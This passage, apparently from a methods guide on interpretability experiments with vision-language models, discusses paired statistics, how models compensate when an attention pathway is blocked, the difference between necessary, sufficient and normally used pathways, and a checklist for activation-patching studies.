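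Keeping the runs paired also makes the estimate more precise. Suppose an intervention on 100 images turns ten correct answers wrong and four wrong answers correct, lowering accuracy from 87% to 81%. The standard error of the six-point loss is 3.7 points, whereas treating the runs as two independent samples would give 5.2 points.

These intervals describe variation between images within one run of the experiment, not how results would change if the software batched the runs differently. Intervals for individual points on a curve also do not cover the curve as a whole. If no answer changes, the bootstrap returns an interval of zero to zero even though the true rate of change could be several per cent, a problem that an exact binomial limit avoids.

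### Compensation

If a model still answers correctly after a researcher blocks a pathway, either the model never used that pathway or another one compensated for it. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* gives the clearest example, in which Qwen3-VL-4B had to name an object.

Paired patching had already shown that the model uses the direct pathway, because it almost always named the object in the image tokens when the question's words supported a different one. The researchers then blocked the final token from attending to the image tokens in every layer. Accuracy stayed at 100% on drawn shapes and rose by 1.4 points, or two more correct answers, on the 146 photographs. Guessing can't explain this success, since the model named only 24.5% of the shapes and 9.6% of the photographed objects when it was given a black image.

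The noise-image experiment shows that the information could have come from the hidden states of the question's words. When the picture was random noise and only those states were restored, the model still named all the drawn shapes and 81.9% of the photographed objects.

The researchers describe this as rerouting, but a simpler mechanism would also fit. The final token may always receive evidence from both places, with the image tokens contributing the stronger signal. Removing that signal would leave the weaker one to determine the answer, and the softmax would also raise the weaker signal's attention weight. The model would not need to detect the block and switch routes. The special tokens may also have carried some of the information.

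The model also seems to compensate in the other direction. For relations between drawn shapes, it followed the question's words in 98% of conflicting pairs. But blocking those words' access to the image lowered accuracy only from 100% to 89.5%, so the model could usually get the relation some other way. The corresponding block lowered accuracy far more on photographs.

Averages can hide cases where compensation fails. Blocking the direct pathway lowered Qwen's accuracy on relations in photographs by 1.5 points overall, but accuracy fell by 9.6 points on one of the five datasets and stayed the same or rose slightly on the other four.

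LLaVA-1.5-7B's results are harder to explain. The study describes its patching results for recognition as similar to Qwen's, with the object's identity passing directly from the image to the final token. But blocking the question tokens from attending to the image lowered LLaVA's accuracy on drawn shapes from 100% to 24.5%, the same as with a black image, while blocking the final token from the image lowered it by only half a point. The knockouts alone would suggest that the information travels entirely through the question tokens. Those tokens may instead carry an instruction about what to look up, without which the final token cannot retrieve the object's identity, or question tokens that have never attended to an image may disrupt LLaVA more than Qwen. The published results don't distinguish between these explanations.

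Text-only models also compensate. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) removed one attention layer from a language model and found that a later layer often made up for part of the loss, which they call self-repair. Self-repair tends to be partial in text-only models, whereas Qwen's accuracy at naming objects hardly changed. This may be because a picture's content reaches many tokens before the model answers, leaving more than one copy to draw on.

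### Necessary, sufficient and normally used

The three experiments on naming objects seem to conflict only if they are taken as answers to one question. These are the results for drawn shapes in Qwen3-VL-4B:

| Claim | Experiment | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The direct pathway is necessary | Block the final token from the image tokens | False: accuracy stays at 100% |
| The question's words are sufficient | Show noise and restore the words' hidden states | True: all answers are correct |
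| The model normally relies on the direct pathway | Put conflicting states into the question's words during a normal run | Supported: every answer follows the image tokens |

A model may normally use a pathway that is not necessary, just as a person may drive to work when they could take the train. A pathway can also be sufficient without normally being used. If knocking out a pathway has no effect, the pathway was not necessary for those questions, but the model may still normally use it. If the knockout lowers accuracy, that is evidence that the pathway was necessary, provided that a control rules out general disruption.

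The patching experiment makes the image tokens and the question's words disagree, and shows which one determines the model's answer. In an ordinary run they agree, so the experiment gives incomplete evidence about normal use. The other source may still raise the probability of the answer they agree on. A researcher could test for this by measuring probabilities instead of counting answers.

### Four conditions for a replay

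Chen and colleagues state four conditions under which the difference between two replayed runs is a causal effect:

- **The intervention is consistent.** "The image is unreadable" must mean the same operation every time, applied to every image entry.
- **The runs don't interfere with one another.** If two runs share a cache and one overwrites it, the other run's result will change.
- **Both runs start from the same state.** They must be identical up to the moment of the intervention.
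- **The intervention doesn't change the later text in the conversation.** Teacher forcing ensures this.

Their code checks some of this automatically, for example by confirming that each new turn adds to the existing text without changing it. The last condition limits the results to one fixed conversation, and an experiment with free continuation deliberately drops it.

### A checklist

1. **Run a self-swap.** The model should continue as it did without the swap. If it doesn't, fix the code before interpreting anything else.

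2. **Swap in an irrelevant change of similar size.** Report the effect next to the main one. If recolouring an object outside the quadrant changes almost as many answers as recolouring one inside it, the main result says little about colour.

3. **Measure the effect of paraphrasing.** This gives a floor that a real effect has to exceed. In Bhowal and colleagues' medical tests, paraphrasing the trace changed at most 3.3% of answers. The floor can be much higher for other measures. In *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, rewording the question about drawn relations lowered the share of answers that followed the question's words from 98.0% to as little as 86.5%, although the task was the same.

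4. **Match the baseline to the intervention.** In one of the fixed-opening tests by Osaka and colleagues, knockout cost 36 points when the question's tokens had no access to the image either. Using runs in which those tokens did have access as the baseline would turn this into 50 points and mix two interventions together.

5. **Resample images, not individual runs.** Keep all the runs on an image together, and use an exact binomial limit when nothing changes.

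6. **Report what the filter removed.** Patching studies often keep only pairs that the model answers correctly on both images. The filter can be mild in itself. In *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, it kept 1,770 of 1,908 mirrored pairs of photographs for the location task. But the researchers had already restricted those pairs to questions with "left" or "right" as the answer, on which Qwen3-VL-4B scored over 95%. On all location questions about photographs it scored 55.7%. The finding that location takes the text-mediated pathway therefore comes from questions the model finds easy, and the route may differ on those it gets wrong. Osaka and colleagues kept every question whether or not the model answered it correctly, which suits a study of accuracy. A patching study can do something similar by repeating its analysis on all pairs with a continuous score, such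 as the logit difference. When comparing models, it should also use the pairs that all of them answered correctly, since otherwise each model is tested on a different set.
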